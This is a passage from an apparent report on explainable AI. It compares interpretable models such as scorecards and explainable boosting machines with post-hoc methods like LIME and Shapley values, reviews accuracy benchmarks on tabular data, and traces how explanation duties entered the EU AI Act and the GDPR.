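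Beaudouin and colleagues' main safeguard is an independent review, modelled on safety rules for offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong, including a citizen's inability to understand and challenge a decision, and estimates how severe and likely each harm is. It must then convince a regulator that its explanations and other measures are sufficient. The regulator can demand improvements, and the final plan is binding and backed by audits and penalties.

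For less risky systems, they would accept an internal committee. But the problem returns if the operator decides which systems are less risky. A law can prevent that by naming the high-risk uses. For instance, the sample assessment in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) places a system that matches applicants with social benefits in one of the AI Act's listed categories, regardless of how risky the office thinks the system is.

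Leslie relies more on records. A team logs its decisions throughout a project so that auditors can later see how it judged the context. The log makes a self-serving judgement easier to discover, but it does not stop a city from acting on one.

Other safeguards give the deployer more to lose from withholding information or making errors. In France, an administrative decision is void if the authority did not tell the person that it used an algorithm. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that correcting mistakes should not place an excessive burden on welfare applicants. If the city had to collect the missing payslip itself, it would have a financial reason to tell the caseworker what caused the flag.

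Courts can also set the level of explanation. When teachers in Houston challenged an algorithm that scored their work, an American court held that the teachers had to be able to replicate their scores to check them for errors, regardless of how much explanation the school district thought they needed.

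## Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and accuracy

A teacher can recalculate a scorecard's result by hand, but not a neural network's, so any organisation that has to let people check their scores has a reason to choose a simple model. The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI also warn that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy.

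A designer can build a model that people can understand and measure how much accuracy it loses, if any, or keep a black-box model and explain its outputs afterwards. The second option preserves accuracy but relies on explanations that may be wrong or incomplete.

### Scorecards

A scorecard is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights. Experts have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when a criminologist gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" to predict who would break the conditions of release. An algorithm can now choose both the items and the points from data.

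*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a five-line model, produced by the RiskSLIM algorithm, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Four of the lines add a point each, including one for two or more earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release. The fifth subtracts a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a total of 0, 50.0% for a total of 1, and 95.3% for the maximum of 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

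To find a model like this, an algorithm minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each term. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a term only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard because the weights must be whole numbers. Rudin warns that the obvious shortcut, rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model, tends to give inaccurate scorecards. A scorecard may therefore perform poorly because its weights were rounded.

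### Additive models

A scorecard changes in jumps, so someone aged 24 gets a point and someone aged 25 does not. A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the outcome, such as default, and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, p. The starting value is b0, and each f is a curve that shows how much an input adds or subtracts. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added while the probability stays between 0% and 100%. For yes-or-no outcomes, this scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

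Suppose a lender's model estimates the log-odds of default by starting at −2.0, adding 0.9 for a missed payment and adding 0.3 for a recent job change. An applicant with both has a total of −0.8, which converts to a 31% chance of default. Without the missed payment, her total would be −1.7, or 15%. The contributions add up exactly only on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, the missed payment adds 13 for someone who has been in the same job for years and 16 for someone who has just changed jobs. Because most applicants don't think in log-odds, a lender that wants them to understand the sum has to translate it.

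Statisticians originally drew the curves with splines, which are smooth segments joined end to end. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds the curves from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It appears in recent comparisons more often than any other additive model.

Some inputs matter only in combination. An additive model can include pairwise terms such as f12(x1, x2), which a reader can view as a coloured map with one input on each axis. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) used an EBM to predict how many people hire bicycles. Adding pairwise terms to its single-input curves cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, which Koike attributes to strong interactions in the data. The hour of the day, for example, presumably matters differently on working days and at weekends.

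Designers can also impose monotonic constraints, which force a curve to move in only one direction. Without one, chance patterns in the data might lead a model to rate an applicant with three missed payments as lower risk than one with two, which would be hard to justify. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure how hard a model is to interpret by counting its inputs, its interactions and the effects that change direction. A constraint distorts the curve where the true relationship changes direction, as it may with age. Designers can put the same constraints on some black boxes, which prevents certain absurd results but doesn't make the rest of the calculation interpretable.

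### When a readable model becomes unreadable

A model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs of inputs. The software keeps only the most useful pairs, but the default setting in Koike's experiments allows five per input, so the model could have 30 curves and 150 maps. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once.

The shapes of the maps can be as much of a problem as their number. Koike argues that the maps an EBM learns are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill or hollow. With 15 such maps, the typical error on the bicycle data was 66.0, clearly better than with single-input curves but worse than with unrestricted maps. Some of the accuracy of pairwise models therefore comes from shapes that are hard to understand.

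Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted the parts an auditor would have to inspect. On 24 real datasets, the average explainable boosting machine (EBM) had 2,278 table cells, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and usually counts as a black box, had 1,674 end points. Krishnamoorthy accepts that the count is only a rough guide. Neighbouring cells form a curve that a reader can understand quickly, whereas the end points are spread across many trees. Even so, an auditor cannot judge from the label "interpretable" alone how long an inspection will take.

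How easy an additive model is to interpret also depends on the reader. A refused applicant needs only her own value from each curve, and most of those values may be close to zero, while the auditor needs all the curves. The decision about one person can therefore be easy to understand even when the model is too large to understand as a whole.

Different algorithms can also fit different curves to the same data, and Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* that the resulting explanations can contradict each other. This matters most to someone who uses a curve to draw conclusions about the world, for instance that changing jobs makes people default. The applicant mainly wants to know how this lender's model treated her, and that model's curves show this exactly.

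### LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

Post-hoc methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a black-box model uses two yes-or-no features, A for a missed payment and B for a recent job change. It estimates the risk of default as 0.10 for people with neither, 0.20 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.50 with both. A man who has both wants to know why his risk is 0.50.

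LIME explains a single output with a local surrogate, a small model that approximates the black box near one case. It makes altered copies of the man's application and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

The example has only four possible applications. If all four count equally, the surrogate gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.15, and puts the man's risk at 0.425 instead of 0.50. If LIME ignores the application with neither feature because it is the furthest from his, the weights become 0.40 and 0.30. This surrogate matches the other three applications exactly but gives someone with neither feature a risk of −0.20, which is impossible.

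The two results differ only in how wide an area around the man's case the method covers. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) lists this setting, known as the kernel width, among the choices that can influence a LIME explanation. Real applications have too many possible variations to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample and may give different answers on different runs. Linear models need LIME least, and according to earlier work described in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), it can be stable for them but is not always stable for nonlinear models.

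LIME has a practical advantage over SHAP, the method based on Shapley values. It gives the user a small working model, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that users can enter other values into it and see what changes.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between a baseline and a particular output among the inputs. The value for input i is:

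φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The method thus adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when i is added.

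With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Rise credited to A | Rise credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The man learns that both features counted against him and that the missed payment counted for more. If the payment record is wrong, he knows it is worth correcting.

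The Shapley values do not show the man what would happen if his circumstances changed. Without the job change, his risk would be 0.20, which is a fall of 0.30, twice the value credited to the job change. The values also do not show that the job change raised his risk only in combination with the missed payment. Another model could give the same values, 0.25 for the missed payment and 0.15 for the job change, while putting the risk at 0.10 with neither feature, 0.35 with the missed payment alone, 0.25 with the job change alone and 0.50 with both. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.20, waiting until he has settled into his job would get him a loan under the first model but not under the second. Because the two explanations are identical, one of them would mislead him if he used it to decide whether to wait.

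If we ignore the log-odds scale, a model with a pairwise term would have 0.10 for A, 0 for B and a separate 0.30 for having both. The Shapley method instead splits that 0.30 equally between A and B.

A model with twenty inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values, although there is a fast method for models made of decision trees. Someone also has to decide how to treat an absent input. A common solution is to fill the gap with values from other people's records, but this can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

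Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The man's risk would be 0.10 without the missed payment and 0.20 without the job change, so removing either one would get him the loan. Anyone with access to the model can confirm both results by running it again. But the lender has to choose which to tell him, and which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender compares a missed payment with a new job. Rudin notes that the smallest change may differ from person to person. One borrower may find it easy to reduce a debt by $1,000, while another could more easily earn extra income.

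### Several explanations of one output

The man could have received three different sets of numbers, each correctly describing some aspect of the same model. LIME with a narrow setting assigns 0.40 to A and 0.30 to B, the Shapley method assigns 0.25 and 0.15, and a method that adds each feature to a clean application assigns 0.10 and 0.

Post-hoc methods can explain the same prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examined how often practitioners run into it and how they resolve it. The paper also cites earlier tests in which LIME, two versions of SHAP and several other methods ranked inputs differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) offers a reason by showing that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the black box around a single case and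 differ only in how they define the surroundings and measure the approximation's error.

Post-hoc explanation methods can rank the same factors differently. An engineer looking for a fault can manage this by picking the method that suits her purpose or trying several. It is worse for a refused borrower, because the lender picks the method. If one method ranks postcode first and another ranks it fifth, the lender can report the second without saying anything false.

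*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. The two-feature example suggests why this might help, although agreement does not prove that an explanation is right. The methods disagreed about the first model because its features interact. In the second model, the effects of A and B add up, and LIME gives 0.25 and 0.15 with either setting, as does adding each feature on its own. Training a model until the methods agree may therefore push it towards being additive, and a designer could have chosen an additive model from the start.

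### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in a 2019 paper that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The paper is the standard statement of that position.

She first calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where she says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. A well-known chart of the trade-off, from a US defence research programme, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She adds that understanding a model can help people improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results let the team correct the data, which improved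 performance much more.

She also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. An explanation can also match the outputs while attributing them to the wrong inputs. A model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record may make predictions that correlate with race, and a surrogate might then identify race as the reason, although the model never used it.

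Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, which she suspects many judges do not know. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

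This is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weaker one against black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin writes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short public list can replace a long secret one, but not that a short list can match a neural network. For that claim, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending.

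Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad. It holds for a surrogate that imitates an entire black box, but a statement about one case can be exactly true without reproducing the model. If a lender tells a borrower that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, and has tested this, the statement is correct. Exact Shapley values are also correct as summaries, and Rudin herself suggests calling such results summaries or trends. Her objection still holds in part, because these explanations leave out a great deal and a borrower cannot tell from them what is missing.

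*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the trade-off as real and adds that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. That difficulty also complicates Rudin's report that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She lets each field define interpretability for itself, and a broader definition makes counterexamples harder to find.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more work and that many organisations lack people who can build them. In her view, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. But a lender pays for the analyst, while refused applicants bear much of the harm from a flawed model, so the lender may weigh the two differently. She also accepts that explanations can expose mistakes. Researchers found that their network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in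 the image, a problem that even an explained black box would have revealed.

She therefore considers two rules. The stronger one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule resembles the question in the guidelines' pilot checklist about trying the simplest model, but it would produce a figure that outsiders could examine.

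### What recent comparisons on tables found

Much of the recent evidence on Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns, such as a lender's. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a trade-off could still be common.

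The difference can be small, as in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, which uses AUC. In lending, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 24 real datasets, the average was 0.9094 for LightGBM, a black box made of many decision trees, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. Out of 10,000 such pairs of borrowers, LightGBM would put 14 more in the right order than the EBM. Three methods that produce much shorter models, with about 135 parts each, scored between 0.8980 and 0.9003, or 91 to 114 fewer correct pairs than LightGBM. In this comparison, making a model short enough to read in full reduced accuracy much more than making it additive, as the EBM is.

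*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best overall. The methods ranked clearly when predicting a quantity, but most performed so similarly when sorting cases into two classes that no stable ranking emerged. A lender that only wants to predict default or repayment may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a simpler method, though it has to check this on its own data. Methods that search for especially compact models took considerably longer to train.

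The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. A lender gives such a network its past loans and a new application, and the network returns an estimate without further training. According to *TabTune* (2025), these networks are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than models made of many decision trees.

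The public benchmark *TabArena* lets readers compare them with additive models. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial tasks and poor data. The benchmark rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of comparisons, and an untuned random forest, another model built from decision trees, is set at 1,000 points.

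Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a second measure, "improvability", is useful. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as how much lower the best method's error was than the given model's, averaged over the datasets. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new foundation model and listed it among 99 methods in October 2026.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
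|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 988 | 33.8% |
| LightGBM, default settings | Black box | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| EBM, default settings | Interpretable | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Black box | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| TabAbax | Foundation model | 1,676 | 11.1% |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform about equally well. Tuning, which here includes combining several versions of a model, helps LightGBM much more. The tuned LightGBM should beat the tuned EBM on about 71% of datasets, and TabAbax should beat it on about 92%. Measured by improvability, the gap between the tuned EBM and LightGBM was about twice as large for predicting quantities as for classification. An insurer estimating the cost of claims may therefore give up more accuracy by using an EBM than a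 lender predicting default would.

The averages hide cases where interpretability brings no meaningful loss of accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The gap is well within the 0.005 margin that the study had set in advance as too small to matter. The EBM scored the 88,413 people in the test group in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took more than 19 minutes.

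Rudin's claim has therefore held up fairly well against the tree-based black boxes she was writing about, especially for classification. Foundation models have since made her claim harder to defend as a general rule for tabular data. The guidelines say that explainability may reduce accuracy, which fits the evidence better than saying it always or never does.

TabArena covers only datasets in which new cases resemble old ones, but a lender's applicants change with the economy. Benchmarks also use fixed datasets, so they cannot measure what Rudin's team gained in New York by reading its models and correcting the data.

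Researchers are also trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the final step so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified models performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A lender could then show which past borrowers counted towards a refusal and how much, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant, because the earlier steps that determine similarity remain opaque. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a small network that produces Shapley-style values along with each prediction. Its AUC of 0.848 matched that of a network of the same design without explanations, but was lower than the 0.872 of a leading foundation model.

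A team can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. A lender that did this would know how many fewer mistakes its black box makes than the simpler models.

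### Images and text

These results do not carry over to photographs or written documents. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and a reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel, because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and the sky in the next. An additive model of text could give each word a weight, but it would treat "always paid, never late" and "never paid, always late" as the same sentence.

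Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She thinks designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example by using networks that compare new images with earlier cases. Such a network is easier to question than an ordinary one, but nobody could recalculate its output by hand, as they could with a scorecard.

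A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but it doesn't show how the model used them. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a network classified a picture as a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why the picture might contain a flute.

An organisation can sometimes avoid choosing between interpretability and accuracy by splitting the task. A lender could use a neural network to extract an applicant's salary and start date from an employer's letter, then enter both in a scorecard. The applicant can check the two facts and the scorecard's arithmetic without understanding how the network works. This works only if everything that matters in the input fits into a few fields that a person can verify, so it would not work for a tumour's texture on a scan.

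## How the idea passed into binding EU law

EU law regulates what an organisation that uses a model, and the people the model affects, can find out about it, but does not tell a lender whether to build a scorecard or a neural network. The main rules are in two regulations that apply directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applied when the expert group wrote its guidelines. The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and refers to the guidelines by name. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators around the world have mostly produced.

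### From seven requirements to a recital

An EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it creates no duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. A lawyer can therefore cite the guidelines where an article is unclear, which gives them more weight than voluntary recommendations usually have.

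Recital 27, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* page, summarises the guidelines. It lists the seven requirements and calls them "non-binding ethical principles", but omits the four principles from which the experts derived them, so the word "explicability" does not appear. It defines transparency as "appropriate traceability and explainability", telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights.

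Under the 2019 guidelines, organisations were to explain decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. Recital 27 provides only for informing those people of their rights. It reduces the guidelines' sentence on context to the word "appropriate" and does not mention the severity of errors as a test of what is appropriate. Lawmakers wanted developers to apply the principles "when possible" and to use them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

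Other parts of the transparency requirement became binding. The Act's rules on logs and technical documentation cover traceability. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. According to the European Commission, it has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers even chatbots that are clearly not high-risk. The pilot checklist's question about trying the simplest and most interpretable model has no counterpart in the articles on transparency, oversight or explanation.

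### Severity by list

The 2019 Guidelines leave each organisation to judge how severe an error would be. The AI Act replaces much of that judgement with lists. Annex III names high-risk uses, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, recruitment, decisions on public benefits, and some assessments of whether someone will reoffend. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that falls under a safety law listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices come under the Act this way.

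The lists settle some cases that the guidelines' footnote on shopping and parole left open. A lender can no longer argue that a refused loan is a minor matter, because lawmakers have put credit scoring in the high-risk category. A model that raises a driver's premium by €200 is outside that category because the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance. But the lists are cruder than case-by-case judgement, since they put a €50 loan and a mortgage in the same category, although being refused a mortgage usually does far more harm.

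Providers can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplifies the registration of exempted systems but still requires providers to document their assessment, which authorities can ask to see. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a lender could not use it for a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default.

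The Act does not set different levels of explanation within the high-risk category. Its articles use words such as "sufficiently", "appropriate" and "commensurate", so someone still has to decide what these words require of a particular model.

### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13, as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how well the system works for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical features that help explain its output.

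Suppose the lender buys its neural network from a software company. The network returns an estimate of 31%, and according to the manual, about 31 in 100 such applicants default. The loan officer can now interpret the output in the sense that she knows what the figure means, but not in the stricter sense of knowing what produced it. Recital 72 supports the stricter sense, because it says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 72*). The wording of Article 13 supports the weaker sense, because it refers to interpreting the output and treats explanatory features as something a system may or may not have.

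Even on the stricter reading, Article 13 does not require an interpretable model. A provider could offer a post-hoc explanation with each estimate. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help providers comply.

The phrase "appropriate type and degree of transparency" resembles the Guidelines' sentence on context, but under Article 13 the degree depends on what providers and deployers need to fulfil their duties under Section 3 of the same chapter. The severity of an error matters only indirectly, because it helped determine which systems were listed as high-risk.

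The deployer's duties in Section 3 include telling people that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* sets out. The duty to explain such a decision is in Article 86, in a different chapter. If the AI Act is read literally, a provider could supply enough transparency for a lender to meet its Section 3 duties but not enough for it to explain why it refused a loan. A court might close this gap by relying on the recitals, but it would be safer for the lender to require the information in its contract with the provider.

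A lender that builds its own network is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions for its own staff. It also judges whether those instructions are good enough, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an assessment by an independent body. Authorities can check the other systems later.

### Oversight in proportion to risk

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to the context sentence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider either builds them into the system, where technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

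The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Interpretation tools are an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output, so a provider does not have to include them in every system, let alone use an interpretable model.

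Lawmakers were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people's faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article specifies how many people must check a match, but not how well they must understand the system. Similarly, a loan officer can have full authority to reverse a refusal but lack the information she needs to judge when to do so.

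### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions in the Act that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

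Article 86 is stronger than the guidelines in several respects. The guidelines could only recommend that organisations explain their decisions, and only "to the extent possible", a qualification that Article 86 omits. The guidelines' sentence on context is about wrong outputs, whereas a person can invoke Article 86 even if the system was right about them. That person also has a say in how serious the effect is, because the decision has to affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

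Much depends on what counts as a "main element" of a decision. The lender might write that its network put the applicant at 31%, that its cut-off is 20% and that an officer confirmed the refusal. That describes the system's role and gives the figure that decided the case, but the applicant still doesn't know that a missed payment raised her estimate. The European consumer organisation BEUC would not accept such a letter, because it argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The experts gave the same purpose in 2019, and Recital 7 supports reading the article that way, although the article itself doesn't mention contesting a decision.

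On the stricter view, the lender has to find out which factors affected the estimate, which it could do with a scorecard or, less reliably, a post-hoc method. Article 86 therefore makes an interpretable model more attractive but does not require one.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. Most AI medical devices fall outside the article because they are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I instead. A borrower who is refused a loan therefore has the right, but a patient whom diagnostic software wrongly rates as healthy does not, although the error could kill her. The guidelines' sentence on context suggests that the patient should have the stronger right, or at least an equal one.

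There are exceptions. Annex III includes systems that prioritise emergency patients, and the amended Act provides for systems that fall under both annexes. Lawmakers may also have assumed that doctors' existing duties to inform patients were enough, but that is a guess, and those duties do not necessarily require doctors to explain how software reached its result.

### What data protection law already required

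The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions where a contract requires them, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law allows them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

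Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, an organisation must tell a person on request whether it makes automated decisions about them of the kind covered by Article 22. If it does, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for them.

Scholars have argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that people could demand a general account of how a system works, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights. *The explanation dialogues* similarly argues that nobody can contest a decision without some understanding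 of it.

The wording better supports Wachter and her colleagues, since lawmakers could have put the right to an explanation in an article and did not. Their opponents' reading better accounts for the right to contest, and the EU's Court of Justice has since largely accepted it in a case about a credit score. France and Hungary had already written a right to an explanation into national law.

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018, had also taken a fairly demanding view. Under its guidance, a lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant, and should tell applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness. A lender may protect its trade secrets, but it cannot use them as a reason to refuse all information.

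Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. It does not apply if the loan officer looks at the network's estimate and then really decides for herself. The applicant may still have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output even if a person made them. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In practice, the GDPR should therefore govern most explanations of fully automated refusals, and the AI Act those in which a person took part.

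### Nine legal experts and a refused loan

Whether current explanation methods produce "meaningful information" is partly an empirical question, and *The explanation dialogues* put it to specialists in the GDPR. Of about 30 academics and practitioners contacted, nine completed a questionnaire. The study also included six interviews of about half an hour each.

The researchers invented a bank that refuses credit to anyone whose risk score reaches 0.5. Its model combined many decision trees, was trained on real German credit data and classified 81.5% of applicants correctly. The questionnaire asked each expert to act as the bank's legal adviser and assess explanations for two refused customers, only one of whom the model had rightly rated as high-risk.

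All nine saw a SHAP chart of the factors that influenced the model's decisions overall. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactual examples from the DiCE method, and a pair of if-then rules from the LORE method. One rule gave the grounds for the refusal, and the other showed what would have reversed it.

The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They rated the overall chart as the least useful, because it contained nothing about the customer. Opinion on the other methods was divided:

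| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could she use it to check whether the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The gap between contesting a refusal and checking its lawfulness makes sense, because a counterfactual table can show an applicant that the bank has recorded the wrong savings balance, but not whether the bank was entitled to consider her savings or whether it treats similar people alike. One interviewee pointed out that the explanations mostly lacked the arguments a refused person would want to make. Others asked for a justification of the decision as well as an explanation of how the model reached it, much as Babic and colleagues propose.

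Whether the model had been right about the customer made little difference to the experts. The researchers conclude that people should receive the same amount of information whether or not a decision favours them, because even a successful applicant may want to check that the bank treated her lawfully. One interviewee thought that more significant decisions call for more detail, which is close to the Guidelines' sentence on context. The researchers recommend explaining both the whole model and the individual case, and adding a plain-language text that gives the reasons for the decision.

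Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and only four of them saw the if-then rules. The bank was imaginary, the explanations were truthful by design, and no borrower took part. The study left out models that are interpretable from the start, so it cannot show whether a scorecard would have satisfied the experts. But if specialists struggled with the charts, a bank should not assume that its customers will find them meaningful.

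### The position in December 2026

The provisions on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III and by a year for products listed in Annex I. The table shows each party's obligations and when they start to apply.

| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
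| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that decides, to the person | Meaningful information about the logic | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, to the person | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | 25 May 2018 |
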